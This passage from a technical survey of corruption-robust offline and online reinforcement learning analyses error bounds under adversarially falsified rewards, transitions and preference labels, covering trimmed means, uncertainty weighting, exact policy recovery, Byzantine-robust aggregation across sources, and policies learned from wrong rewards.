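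The upper and lower bounds have the same dependence on √ε, σ and 1/(1−γ), but only the upper bound has a factor of 1/ξ. Maity and Mitra attribute this factor to false rewards for the least-visited pair, which make its mean harder to estimate. But under the Huber model their adversary can't concentrate false rewards on that pair, so about a fraction ε of each pair's rewards are false.

The factor seems to come from the proof. An earlier lemma bounds the contamination error in every pair's estimated reward by order σ√ε, with no dependence on ξ. The proof adds up these errors over time as if a pair received an update at every step. A pair that gets 5% of the visits receives only 5% of the updates, so counting only those updates would cancel the factor of 20.

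A simpler learner shows that the floor doesn't contain 1/ξ when ε is small. With unlimited data, it learns the transition probabilities exactly, because the adversary never changes a state, and it estimates every mean reward to within an error e of order σ√ε. It can then compute the best policy for the estimated rewards. An error of at most e at each step changes any policy's discounted return by at most e/(1−γ), so the computed policy's return is within 2e/(1−γ) of the best policy's.

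This argument bounds the suboptimality of a policy, whereas the published lower bound concerns only estimated values. With a single action there is only one possible policy, but the construction is easy to extend by adding a second action that always gives a reward of 0. The first action is then best in task 1 and the second in task 2, and a learner that takes the wrong one at every step loses about 0.5. Every learner loses at least about 0.25 on average in one of the tasks. For this adversary and small ε, the floor for policies is therefore also of order σ√ε/(1−γ). Neither calculation is in the paper.

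An adversary who could choose which rewards to falsify would do more damage. With 20 equally visited pairs and ε = 0.01, it could falsify 20% of one pair's rewards and hide a difference in means of σ√0.2, or 0.45σ, instead of 0.1σ. In general the hidden difference is of order σ√(ε/ξ), so even this adversary would justify a factor of only 1/√ξ. In the tabular case with the best possible coverage, the offline floor is of order dHε when false rewards lie in [0,1] and of order σH√(dε) when rewards are heavy-tailed.

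### The earlier results on Q-learning and value estimation

The 2024 paper treats the synchronous setting and a stronger adversary, who can rewrite the rewards of all pairs in a fraction ε of the rounds. For ε below 1/16, its robust algorithm has a contamination error of order r̄√ε/(1−γ), where r̄ is a bound on the size of genuine rewards. The abstract gives the rate as ε, but the theorem has √ε. Maity and Mitra conjecture that √ε is unavoidable, because rewards between −r̄ and r̄ can have variance as large as r̄², and robust mean estimation with variance σ² has an unavoidable error of order σ√ε.

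The conjecture is wrong for bounded rewards. The proof of the σ√ε floor needs genuine rewards of size σ/√ε, which is 10r̄ when σ = r̄ and ε = 0.01. A learner who knows r̄ can clip every observed reward to the permitted range and average the results. Contamination then shifts the average by at most 2r̄ε, or 0.02r̄ in this example. The paper mentions a similar rule that ignores rewards larger than r̄, but does not adopt it because it can fail when genuine rewards are unbounded. The last part of the paper extends the algorithm to unbounded rewards, for which √ε is the correct rate.

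*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies the easier problem of estimating how good a fixed policy is. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this with updates like those of Q-learning, but without the maximum over actions. The paper represents values as linear functions of known features and assumes that the reward at each step is false with probability ε. For any ε above zero, an adversary who chooses the false rewards can make ordinary TD learning converge to any feature weights it wants.

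The proposed remedy, Robust-TD, replaces the trimmed mean with a median of means. It divides the past data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so a false reward can distort only its own group's average. The contamination term in its expected squared error is of order ε, which corresponds to an error of order √ε, the same rate as in the bounds for Q-learning.

The lower bound for TD learning is again of order σ√ε/(1−γ). The upper bound on the squared error also contains the number of features and 1/ξ², and Maity and Mitra acknowledge that they have no lower bound to support the dependence on ξ. As in the Q-learning paper, every state-action pair or state has the same expected share of false rewards, so the drug example's construction does not justify such a factor in the tabular case.

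All three papers assume that the adversary changes only rewards. The 2026 paper leaves false transitions to future work, along with Q-learning for tasks too large for a table. A false next state would affect the update through the maximum over future values, which can be as large as the whole discounted return. The trimmed mean of the rewards would not remove this error.

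## Nonlinear models, sparse features and preference labels

For a fixed dataset, the unavoidable loss in a tabular or linear MDP grows with d, the number of separate unknowns, because the adversary can aim all its false records at one of them. Many tasks have no obvious d. A neural network may have millions of weights that an adversary can't attack one at a time, and a hospital may take 10,000 measurements from each patient but need only three of them. In such cases, the unavoidable loss must depend on something other than the number of weights or features.

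### Value functions from a general class

Ye and colleagues let the learner choose its value estimates from any class F of functions, such as all neural networks of a given size. They assume that F contains the exact result of every backward step of value iteration. In place of d, their bound has 1/ξ_F, where ξ_F is the largest number for which

average of (f − f′)² over the data ≥ ξ_F × (largest difference between f and f′)²

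holds for every two functions f and f′ in F. If ξ_F is small, two functions can agree on almost all the data and still differ greatly somewhere. In a table, ξ_F is the uniform coverage ξ.

Suppose a hospital has given 100 different doses of a drug, from 1% to 100% of the maximum, equally often. If the cure rate can be any function of the dose, two possible functions may differ at only one dose, so ξ_F is 1/100. An adversary who controls 1% of the records can then make one useless dose look perfect. If the cure rate is proportional to the dose, two functions that differ at one dose differ at all of them, and ξ_F is about 0.34. In this case, the same adversary can shift a least-squares estimate of the cure rate at the full dose by only about 0.03.

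Ye and colleagues measure corruption by ζ, the total amount by which it moves the expected targets, rather than by the number of false records. A hundred targets that each move by 0.01 contribute as much to ζ as one that moves by 1. At each step of each trajectory, the adversary sees the state and action and may change the distribution of the reward and the next state.

With n trajectories and rewards that add up to at most 1 per episode, the suboptimality is at most of order

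H√(ln N/(ξ_F n)) + ζ/(ξ_F n),

where N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. The size of the class appears only in the first term, which is sampling error. In a linear MDP with the best possible coverage, 1/ξ_F is of order d, and the second term becomes dζ/n.

### How uncertainty weighting works

The linear dependence on ζ comes from the weights in the regression. Ordinary least squares gives every record the same weight, which leads to the √ε in several earlier bounds. Ye and colleagues instead divide each record's squared error by

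σ² = max(1, u/α),

where α is a setting of the algorithm and u measures how uncertain the fit is at that record. More exactly, u is the largest possible difference between two functions at that record, relative to their total weighted difference over the whole dataset. For linear functions it is about √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the weighted sum of φφᵀ over the data. A record that few others resemble has a large u and therefore counts for less.

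For example, the earlier attack on least squares gave 1% of the records a feature of 1 instead of 0.1 and a false reward of 1, which raised the prediction for ordinary records from 0 to about 0.05. With 10,000 records and α = 0.01, the weighting sets σ² to about 9.4 for the false records and leaves it at 1 for the rest. This lowers the prediction for ordinary records to just under 0.01, the fraction of records that are false.

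The weights and u depend on each other. An online learner can avoid this by computing each new record's weight from the records before it. Offline, the algorithm starts with σ² = 1 everywhere, computes u, updates the weights and repeats until no σ² grows by more than a factor of two in a round. The process ends because the σ² values can only rise and have an upper limit. In the example it takes two rounds.

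The weights limit how much false targets can distort the fit. If L is the total weighted squared error of the fit, false targets add at most about αζ√L to L, so √L is at most of order αζ plus sampling error. Ye and colleagues keep αζ as small as the sampling error by setting α to H√(ln N)/ζ, which requires the learner to know ζ.

In a one-step table, the method gives all records of an action the same weight, so the weights don't change that action's average reward. They change only the penalty for uncertainty, which for an action with m records becomes the larger of √(ln N/m) and ζ/m, up to constants. The first is the usual penalty for sampling error, and the second is the penalty ε/m from the discussion of partial coverage, with m now a count instead of a share.

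Ye and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on three simulated walking and running tasks. It estimates u from the disagreement among ten networks. Under four kinds of corruption, its average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method with equal weights. About two thirds of this gain came from one task, the half-cheetah, and the results varied widely across the ten random seeds. Ye and colleagues tuned α instead of deriving it from a known ζ, so the experiments provide more evidence for weighting than for the bound.

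### Where the matching lower bound applies

Theorem 2 of the same paper gives a lower bound of order ζ/(ξ_F n), which holds even when the learner is given ζ. The proof uses a tabular MDP adapted from the tree construction behind the dHε bound. The proof therefore shows that dζ/n is unavoidable for linear MDPs as a group, but not that every class F has a lower bound of order ζ/(ξ_F n).

Some function classes have a lower error floor than tables do. Suppose the cure rate is proportional to the dose and every patient in the file received a tenth of the full dose. Two candidate functions differ ten times as much at the full dose as in the data, so ξ_F is 0.1² = 0.01. If ζ/n is 0.001, the adversary can move the average outcome in the file by 0.001, which changes the estimate for the full dose by 0.01. The term ζ/(ξ_F n) is 0.1, ten times as large as that change. The adversary gains less than it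 would in a table, where it can hide a large difference in a few records, because here it has to hide the difference in every record.

### Learning transition probabilities

A learner can also estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* analyses this approach when the learner knows the rewards and only the transitions are corrupted. The learner chooses a model from a class by maximum likelihood, with weights of the kind just described. Distances between the models' next-state predictions replace differences between value functions.

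The measure of corruption for each transition is the largest relative change in the probability of any possible next state. Changing a success rate from 50% to 51% counts as 0.02, while changing it from 1% to 2% counts as 1, although the total variation distance is the same in both cases. For each step of the episode, the adversary has a total corruption budget of C across all T episodes, and it can't produce a transition that would be impossible in the genuine task.

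For online learning, Theorem 4.2 shows that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

(H−2)(d−1)C/64

on some linear MDP, even if it knows C, provided T is at least of order dCH + H². Rewards again add up to at most 1 per episode. The paper's algorithm has a corruption term of order CH times the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs at which two models can still disagree noticeably after nearly agreeing on all the earlier ones. In linear MDPs it is of order d, so the bounds match there up to logarithms. For other classes, the eluder dimension appears only in the upper bound.

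With C = εT, the lower bound on average loss during learning is of order dHε per episode. This doesn't by itself limit how good the final policy can be, because the bound comes from losses during early visits to each of H stages, and a learner might recover once the adversary has used up its allowed corruption. To keep the final policy wrong, the adversary has to spread its false data over all T episodes, as in the example with 100 treatments.

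For offline learning, the coverage coefficient ξ_M is defined like ξ_F, but uses total variation distances between models' predictions instead of differences between functions. Theorem 5.6 gives a lower bound of order C/(ξ_M T), while the algorithm's corruption term is CH/(ξ_M T). The paper suggests that the extra H in the upper bound may be hidden in the coefficient. In the task used for the lower bound, ξ_M shrinks like 1/H because each stage appears in only a fraction of the trajectories.

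### The remaining factor of H

A different example shows that poor coverage can't explain the whole gap. An episode has 101 steps, and the learner earns a reward of 1 if more than half of them succeed. At each step it chooses one of 20 actions, 19 of which succeed half the time. The last, a′, succeeds 51% of the time in task 1 and 49% in task 2. The data contain all actions equally often at every step, so ξ_M is 1/20 regardless of H.

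The adversary needs 0.02 of corruption per use of a′ to make it look like the other actions. The dataset contains T/20 uses of a′ at each step, so a budget C of about 0.001T is enough. A policy that always takes a′ wins 58% of episodes in task 1 and 42% in task 2, against 50% without a′. Confusing the tasks loses 0.08, which is four times C/(ξ_M T). With a hundred times as many steps and a tenth of the corruption, the loss is still 0.08, but C/(ξ_M T) falls to 0.002. The ratio of the loss to C/(ξ_M T) therefore grows tenfold, in proportion to √H.

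A full factor of H looks too large under this measure of corruption. A relative change of c in the next-state probabilities moves the expected value of the next state by at most c times that value's standard deviation. In an episode worth at most 1, these standard deviations add up to at most √H/2 on average. If a full proof confirms this argument, the missing factor is √H. Neither calculation is in the paper.

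The answer changes if the adversary can falsify a fraction ε of the transitions outright. In the example of the machine that stops for good, the adversary can erase a 1% chance of stopping by changing one record in a hundred. Measured by relative change, the same attack counts as 1 for every use of the action, which is a hundred times as much. When corruption is measured by the fraction of records changed, the example does justify a full factor of H, so interpreting a bound's dependence on the horizon requires knowing how the bound defines corruption.

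### When only a few features matter

Tran and colleagues study linear MDPs in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner doesn't know which. The number of features may exceed the number of trajectories N. Contamination follows the replacement model, applied to whole trajectories.

Here every feature can lie between −1 and 1, whereas the earlier bounds limit the length of the whole feature vector to 1. This change removes the upper limit of 1/d on ξ. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, ξ is 1 for any d.

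With uniform coverage, their contamination term is of order H³s√ε/ξ. The sampling term depends on d only logarithmically, so the bound can be useful even when d is larger than N. With the same features, they put the earlier bound from Zhang and colleagues at H²√d·ε/ξ. Leaving out H and ξ, when d = 10,000, s = 3 and ε = 1%, the older term is 1 and the new one is 0.3. But the older term is linear in ε, so it is smaller when ε is below 0.09%, if there are enough data for it to apply.

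Tran and colleagues suspect that s√ε can be improved, because it comes directly from the error of the efficient regression method they use. They give no lower bound in s and ε, but one follows from the construction with many actions. If s actions each have their own feature and all other features are irrelevant noise, the adversary can concentrate on one action and hide a difference of order sε. Here ξ is 1/s, so the upper bound is of order s²√ε even for a single step. The unavoidable error for this family could lie anywhere between these two bounds.

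### Why penalties at every state become too large

With partial coverage, robust value iteration subtracts a penalty in every situation. Suppose the data contain 10,000 genotypes equally often, each with its own feature, and a treatment has an unusual effect on three of them. If a regression has a root-mean-square error of e over the dataset, all of that error may fall on one genotype, where it would be √10,000 × e, or 100e. The learner doesn't know which genotype that is, so it must subtract 100e for every patient, even though the average error over all patients is at most e.

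Value iteration can't simply use the average, because it chooses its policy after estimating the values and so favors actions whose values are overestimated. In general, only a penalty that holds in every situation prevents this. Knowing that few features matter doesn't reduce the penalty in this example, since any of the 10,000 could matter.

Tran and colleagues illustrate the problem with features that are independently 0 or 1. They calculate a large absolute gap between the two ways of averaging, but the larger quantity is only about twice the smaller. The genotype example shows a gap that grows with d. Both examples concern the guarantee, and neither proves that value iteration itself would choose a bad policy.

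The actor-critic method reverses the order. The actor first fixes a policy. From the value estimates that fit the data well enough and use at most s features, the critic chooses the one that gives this policy the lowest value at the start of the episode. The actor shifts probability toward actions with high estimated values, and the process repeats. Since the policy is fixed before the critic evaluates it, only its total value needs to be a safe underestimate. In the genotype example, the critic can allow for a large error for a few genotypes but not for all of them at once.

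This gives a contamination term of order H³√(sκε), where κ compares the best policy's data with the dataset along directions that involve at most 2s features. The factor √s may also be unnecessary. By the definition of κ, the squared error under the best policy is at most κ times the squared error in the data, and applying this bound directly to the critic's error seems to give a term of order H³√(κε).

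The regression behind this bound searches over subsets of both features and records, which is infeasible for large problems. A polynomial-time regression has a squared error of order √ε instead of ε. The policy's loss depends on the square root of the squared error, so the bound becomes H³√(sκ)·ε^(1/4). For one step, s = 3, κ = 2 and ε = 1%, the term is 0.24 with the subset search and 0.77 with the polynomial-time regression.

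Even the ε^(1/4) version isn't a polynomial-time algorithm overall, because the critic still has to search for an estimate that uses at most s features, and Tran and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this without further assumptions. Without that limit on features, the factor √(sκ) can grow to √(dκ).

The earlier example of a small drug dose, which showed that an error of order √ε is unavoidable under partial coverage, has only two relevant features, so this limit applies even when s is 2. The exponent 1/4 is avoidable, because the slower method does better on the same data. It remains open whether every efficient method must have a larger error than the slower one.

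### Learning from preferences

Sometimes the data contain no rewards, only people's judgments about which of two trajectories is better. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* treats this case for linear MDPs. Contamination is counted in comparisons, each made up of two trajectories and a label, any of which may be false. The paper uses the replacement model, although it calls it Huber contamination.

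The labels follow a logistic model. If the total rewards of two trajectories differ by x, a person prefers the better one with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two trajectories with equal reward are each preferred half the time, and if their rewards differ by 1, the higher one is preferred 73% of the time. The learner fits a reward model by choosing the weights that make the observed labels most likely. To defend against false labels, it maximises the likelihood of only the best-fitting fraction 1−ε of the comparisons. It alternates between choosing which comparisons to keep and refitting the weights, until the likelihood improves by less than ε². If the trajectories may also be false, it first rescales and filters their features. Dropping the worst-fitting comparisons removes those that clearly contradict the rest, but it doesn't remove false labels that look plausible.

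With uniform coverage, the learner passes the fitted rewards to robust value iteration, which works on a separate part of the data. With partial coverage, it keeps a set of plausible reward models and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over that set. The bounds depend on what the data cover:

| Coverage | Contamination term |
|---|---|
| Uniform coverage ξ | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ × ε^(1−o(1)) |
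| Relative condition number κ | H²dk√(κε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(κε)^(1/4) |
| Generalized coverage ratio ν | νkH²d^(3/2)√ε |

The factor k describes how sensitive the fitted rewards are to the labels. ε^(1−o(1)) stands for ε·e^√(log(1/ε)), which slowly approaches a linear rate as ε shrinks. At ε = 1% it is 0.086, only slightly below √ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01% it is 0.002, about a fifth of √ε.

The ε^(1/4) in the middle row appears to come from the method. Robust value iteration returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so the learner has to estimate how the value changes as the reward model changes. If the values are wrong by √ε, a slope estimated from two points a distance δ apart is wrong by about √ε/δ, plus an error of order δ from the spacing. The total is smallest when δ = ε^(1/4), which leaves an error of order ε^(1/4). The method is also very slow, needing about three trillion runs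 of robust value iteration when H = d = 10, ε = 1% and constants are set to 1.

The method in the last row avoids this by using a new offline algorithm that also returns the slope. It improves the rate to √ε with far fewer runs, but it needs a different coverage assumption, so not all of the improvement comes from the algorithm.

### Why the horizon can appear in an exponent

The paper treats the sensitivity k as a constant, but it can depend heavily on the horizon. Near a preference rate p, a small change in the labels changes the inferred reward difference by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. This factor is 4 for an even split, so if 1% of the labels are false, the inferred difference moves by about 0.04. The factor is about 150 for a true difference of 5 and nearly 500 million for a difference of 20. If each step can earn a reward of 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by H over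 a horizon of H steps, and the factor is about e^H. This would explain the exponential dependence on H in the analysis in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, the 2026 paper that extends the problem to several agents.

For some datasets, this sensitivity makes some policy error unavoidable. Suppose doctors have compared each of two treatments, a and b, with no treatment, but never with each other. Half of the comparisons concern a. No treatment has a return of 0 and b has a return of 12. Treatment a has a return of 20 in task 1 and 5 in task 2.

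In task 1, practically every label comparing a with no treatment favors a. In task 2, 99.3% do. If the adversary flips the other 0.7%, which is about 0.34% of all comparisons, the data from the two tasks look the same. A learner that chooses b loses 8 in task 1, and one that chooses a loses 7 in task 2. Any learner, even one that randomises, loses at least 3.7 out of a possible 20 in one of the tasks. This loss falls slowly as ε decreases, because returns of 19 and 20 look the same until ε is roughly as small as e^(−19).

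The same treatments would be easy to rank if the doctors had compared a with b directly. More than 99.9% of the labels would then favor a in task 1 and b in task 2, and an adversary that controls 0.34% of the comparisons could not hide this difference.

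## When the floor vanishes or shrinks: clear reward gaps and data grouped by source

An error floor is a worst case over tasks, and lower-bound proofs use tasks in which the adversary can only just hide which policy is best. The same share of false data can do much less damage, or none, when one policy is clearly better than the rest or when the learner knows which source supplied each record.

### A gap too large to hide

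The earlier task has one state and 20 actions, sampled equally often, with rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01. If the adversary can change only rewards, it can move one action's average by at most 0.2. If it splits its false records between lowering the best action's average and raising another's, the difference between the two averages still moves by at most 0.2.

If the best action's mean reward is more than 0.2 above every other action's, that action still has the highest average reward in any large contaminated dataset. A learner that picks the action with the highest average then loses no reward, and it doesn't need to know ε. In the earlier lower bound with 20 actions, the mean rewards of the two best actions differed by only 0.1.

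The threshold of 0.2 is exact. Let action b have a mean reward of 0.5, and let a′ have a mean just under 0.7 in one task and just over 0.3 in the other. The adversary can bring the average for a′ to 0.5 in both tasks by changing a fifth of its records. For any gap g below 0.2, the same attack makes every learner lose at least g/2 per step in one of the tasks. The worst-case loss therefore rises with the gap up to 0.2 and then drops to zero.

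When ε is known, a learner can sometimes confirm that it has found the best action. If the highest average in the file is more than 0.2 above the next, no set of false records could have reversed their order. In a large file, the observed gap is certain to exceed 0.2 only if the true gap is above 0.4.

### Exact recovery over many steps

In *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extend this idea to tabular tasks with H steps. They argue that error bounds with a permanent contamination term give "the false impression that any data corruption prevents optimal policy learning".

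Their condition depends on the action gap. This is the smallest amount of expected return that an agent can lose by taking one wrong action in a state that an optimal policy visits and acting optimally afterward.

The learner uses pessimistic value iteration with the same penalties as before. If the penalties for reward and transition errors add up to at most b for every state-action pair that an optimal policy uses, the learned policy's value is at most 2Hb below optimal. If 2Hb is also smaller than the action gap, the policy is optimal with high probability.

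Pessimism keeps each action's estimated value at or below its true optimal value, so a wrong action's estimate is below the best action's true value by at least the action gap. At each remaining step, error can lower the best action's estimate by up to b and the penalty can lower it by another b, for a total of at most 2Hb. If the action gap is larger than 2Hb, the best action still has the highest estimate.

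The proof would require much cleaner data if it compared 2Hb with the smallest loss of any suboptimal policy, which is the more obvious approach. Suppose a hospital's policy is wrong only for a condition that one patient in 1,000 has, and the wrong treatment lowers those patients' recovery rate by 30 percentage points. The action gap is 0.3, but the policy loses only 0.0003 per patient on average.

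### Trimmed means and the size of the threshold

Chen and colleagues also allow rewards with infinite variance. They assume only that the average p-th power of a reward's distance from its mean is at most σ^p, for some 1 < p ≤ 2. They estimate each mean reward with a trimmed mean like the one in Maity and Mitra's version of Q-learning.

The earlier argument for finite variance carries over, with cutoffs about σ/ε^(1/p) from the mean instead of σ/√ε. The contamination error is then of order

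ε × σ/ε^(1/p) = σε^(1−1/p).

For p = 2 this is the familiar σ√ε, which is 0.1σ at ε = 0.01. For p = 1.5 it is 0.22σ at the same ε. The paper has a matching lower bound for estimating the mean. Heavier tails also slow learning from clean data. With p = 1.5 the sampling error falls like N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many records.

With enough data, Chen and colleagues guarantee exact recovery if

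2H(Cσε^(1−1/p) + Hε) < action gap.

Here ε is the maximum share of false rewards, and separately of false next states, among the records of each state-action pair at each step. The theorem requires ε to be below 1/32, so it doesn't cover the 20-action example, where the adversary can falsify a fifth of one action's rewards. The simple calculation does cover that example, because a learner who knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1 doesn't need to trim.

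The theorem proves that a threshold exists, but the threshold it guarantees is very low. For rewards with finite variance, the paper's definition makes C equal to 256. No action gap can exceed H, so with σ = 1 the condition can hold only when ε is below about one in 260,000.

The Hε inside the brackets makes the transition term 2H²ε, although the paper's abstract gives its order as εH. The earlier example of a machine that stops for good supports H² if the learner instead chooses between two such machines at the start. Machine B stops with probability ε per step, while machine A never stops in task 1 and stops with probability 2ε per step in task 2. The adversary makes the two machines look alike in both tasks by falsifying a share ε of machine A's transitions.

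When Hε is small, the better machine earns about εH²/2 more than the other, so the adversary can hide an action gap of that size. If the rewards have no noise, the action gap needed to rule out any loss is therefore between about εH²/2 and 2εH². Chen and colleagues leave the exact condition open, and this example isn't in their paper.

### False records that come from a few sources

Suppose 100 hospitals each report outcomes for 10,000 patients who received a new treatment, and ten of the hospitals invent their figures. If an analyst pooled the million records without the hospitals' names, an adversary who controlled a tenth of the records could move the overall recovery rate by up to ten percentage points.

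False figures are much easier to spot when the hospitals' names are attached. If the true recovery rate is 50%, chance moves an honest hospital's rate by about half a point, so a hospital that reports 80% stands out. To pass as honest, a hospital with false figures has to report a rate within a point or two of 50%, and ten such hospitals move the overall average by only a tenth or two of a point.

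The two-point argument still applies if we treat each hospital's batch of n outcomes as one record. If two recovery rates near one half differ by a small Δ, the total variation distance is Δ between single outcomes but about 0.8Δ√n between batches. Under the Huber model, where each hospital's data is false with probability ε, the adversary can hide the difference only if this distance is at most ε/(1−ε). The largest difference it can hide shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At ε = 0.1, this difference is 11 percentage points for single records and about 0.14 points for batches of 10,000. In the choice between a standard and a newer treatment, the unavoidable loss falls from one recovery per 36 patients to about one per 2,900.

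Qiao and Valiant (2017) proved in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that with batches of n records, an error of order ε/√n remains even if the learner has infinitely many batches. If each batch comes from one hospital, collecting more records per hospital reduces this error, but adding hospitals cannot remove it.

### The Weighted-Clique method

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to learning policies. In computer science, a Byzantine participant is one that may send any false information and may collude with others. The paper's method for combining averages, Weighted-Clique, lets sources supply different numbers of records. It became COW, for "clique-overweight", in the 2023 version by Chen and colleagues, which works as follows when at most a share ε of m sources lie:

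1. Each source sends its average and the number of records behind it.
2. The server draws an interval around each average, wide enough that all the honest intervals very probably contain the true mean. More records give a narrower interval.
3. It finds the largest group of sources whose intervals all share a common point.
4. It takes the weighted average of that group's averages. The weights are the numbers of records, except that no source can count for more than the (2εm+1)-th largest source.

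In the example with 100 hospitals, each interval extends about two points on either side of the hospital's rate, for a failure probability of a few percent. The 90 honest intervals all contain 50%, so the largest group has at least 90 members, of which at least 80 are honest. A false average can stay in the group only if its interval overlaps those of the honest members, so it can be at most about six points from the truth. Ten such averages can shift the result by about 0.6 points. The general theorem gives a looser bound of 1.9 points on the error. With a million patients per hospital, this bound falls to 0.19 points.

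For m batches of equal size n, the error bound is of order

(σ/√n)(1/√m + ε√(log m)),

which matches the best possible rate up to the logarithm.

The cap in step 4 stops a source from dominating the average by claiming billions of records, but it also discards information from large honest sources. Some such loss is unavoidable. Suppose 80 honest hospitals have 100 patients each, while ten honest and ten lying hospitals have a million each. The large honest hospitals report a recovery rate of 50%, and the lying ones report 50.5%. The 8,000 patients in the small hospitals are too few to reveal which large group is honest. Chen and colleagues prove in the 2022 version that the error is at least of order 1/√N, where N is the total number of records in the smallest (1−2ε)m honest batches.

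### From averages to policies

For offline learning, the server runs pessimistic value iteration. At each step, every source reports, for each state-action pair, the average of the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The server combines these averages with COW and uses COW's error bound as the penalty. If each of the m sources supplies K transitions per step and all sources cover each pair equally often, the suboptimality relative to a comparison policy is at most of order

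H²√(κS) · (1/√(mK) + ε/√K) + Hu,

where S is the number of states and u is the expected number of steps per episode at which the comparison policy takes an action that too few honest sources have recorded.

The contamination term ε/√K vanishes as K grows, unlike the loss proportional to dε that Zhang and colleagues proved unavoidable for unlabelled transitions.

Source labels limit what an adversary gains by concentrating its false data on one action. Suppose 100 hospitals each supply 1,000 records spread equally over 20 actions, and one hospital lies. It can label all its records a′, so that about 17% of the records of a′ are false, but these all come from one hospital in 100. The honest hospitals have 50 records of a′ each, and if a′ gives a reward 20% of the time, their averages each vary by about 0.06 by chance. If the learner drops the highest and lowest of the 100 averages, the lying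 hospital can move the mean of the rest by only about 0.002, compared with 0.2 without labels.

The last term, Hu, does not shrink as K grows. COW needs reports from at least 2εm+1 sources, which is 21 in the example with ten lying hospitals. If only 15 honest hospitals have tried a treatment, COW may reject it no matter how many patients each has treated. With very long records this requirement is stricter than necessary, because 11 honest hospitals would be enough. Any rate on which 11 hospitals agree must be right, since at least one of them is honest. With only ten honest hospitals, the ten liars could all report the same false rate, and there would be no way to tell which group was honest.

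The online version of the algorithm gives every honest agent the same policy in each episode, so that their batches stay about the same size. When at most about a third of the agents lie, the average loss per honest agent and episode is at most of order

H²S√A · (1/√(mK) + ε/√K)

over K episodes, where A is the number of actions. This also goes to zero. The earlier online adversary could falsify episodes from anywhere and so hide a difference of order Aε, while this one controls the same agents throughout.

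Source labels help only if some sources contain no false data. If 10% of every hospital's records were false, all the averages could shift together, and comparing hospitals would not reveal the contamination. The error floor would be the same as if all the records were in one file.

### When honest sources differ

In both versions of the paper, all honest agents work in the same MDP. They may cover different parts of it, but the same action in the same state has the same expected result for all of them. Real hospitals treat different patients, so their true recovery rates differ.

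Qiao and Valiant allow each honest source's distribution to differ from the target by up to η in total variation distance, and prove that the unavoidable error is then of order η + ε/√n. The η term needs no lies at all. If every honest hospital reports 50% and η is three points, the target could be 47% or 53%. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, give an algorithm with an error of order

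η + ε^(1−1/t)√(t/n)

for any whole number t of at least 4. A larger t brings the power of ε closer to 1 but requires more batches and more computing time.

The η term allows for all honest sources being wrong in the same direction. It is often more realistic to assume that their differences average out, which makes the error smaller but not zero. Suppose the honest hospitals' true rates follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of two points. With 10,000 patients per hospital, their reported rates have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with half a point from chance alone. An adversary can report false averages anywhere in this wider range without standing out. At ε = 0.1, this can move the median hospital's rate by about 0.3 points, compared with 0.07 if all honest hospitals have the same true rate. Longer records would barely reduce this shift, because the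 hospitals' true rates would still differ.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Some offline algorithms learn good policies even when all the rewards in the data are wrong. They appear robust to far more contamination than any of the bounds permit. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on standard datasets, using the true rewards and three wrong versions: zeros, random numbers and the true rewards negated.

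One task is hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. With a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC, policies learned from wrong rewards often did better than the policy that collected the data, and sometimes did better than policies ATAC learned from the true rewards.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism. The hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so a fall leads to situations without data, and a pessimistic algorithm avoids it whatever the rewards are. They call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". In many of these datasets, the robot also earns more true reward when it stays up longer, so a policy that only stays within the data can do well at the actual task.

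Their theorem guarantees a near-optimal policy under three main conditions. The data must cover everything the best policy does, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. The data must also have a "positive bias", which means that any policy that stays within the data and performs well under the wrong rewards also performs well under the true ones.

For example, suppose a hospital's doctors have used only two of 20 treatments. These two cure 60% and 58% of patients, and all the others cure fewer. Even if an adversary falsifies every recorded outcome, a pessimistic learner picks one of the two, so its cure rate is at most two percentage points below the best. The learner benefits from the doctors' choice of treatments, which the adversary hasn't changed.

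If the file covered all 20 treatments equally, pessimism wouldn't rule out any of them, and reversing every outcome would lead the learner to the worst one. The lower bounds for fixed datasets use tasks like this, where the data cover both competing actions and only the falsified records could show which is better. The survival result therefore doesn't contradict them. Uniform coverage gives the smallest contamination terms in the earlier bounds, but it also removes the positive bias unless nearly every policy is good.

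The experiments fit this explanation. On hopper and walker datasets collected by a mixture of policies, there were many ways to stay within the data, and wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than true rewards did. In the half-cheetah datasets, all episodes have the same length, so survival doesn't indicate performance. Policies learned from wrong rewards on these datasets mostly did no better than the policy that collected the data, except on expert data, where staying close to the data is enough to perform well. The algorithm mattered too. With wrong rewards, a popular method called CQL failed almost completely on the walker datasets.

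When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards for hopper and walker, they also removed the transitions that mark the end of an episode. With reversed rewards, those transitions could have taught the algorithm that falling is a good way to stop losing points. The next states in the remaining data were all genuine. An adversary that could falsify next states could make a fall appear to lead back to a familiar situation, and pessimism would then no longer prevent the fall.

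Tests of robust algorithms on such datasets can be misleading, because an algorithm may do well under attack without identifying any false rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards and checking how much its performance drops. Ye and colleagues' experiments with uncertainty weighting look somewhat more convincing by this standard, since about two thirds of the gain came from the half-cheetah task, where staying within the data is usually not enough to perform well.

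## Half or more of the data contaminated

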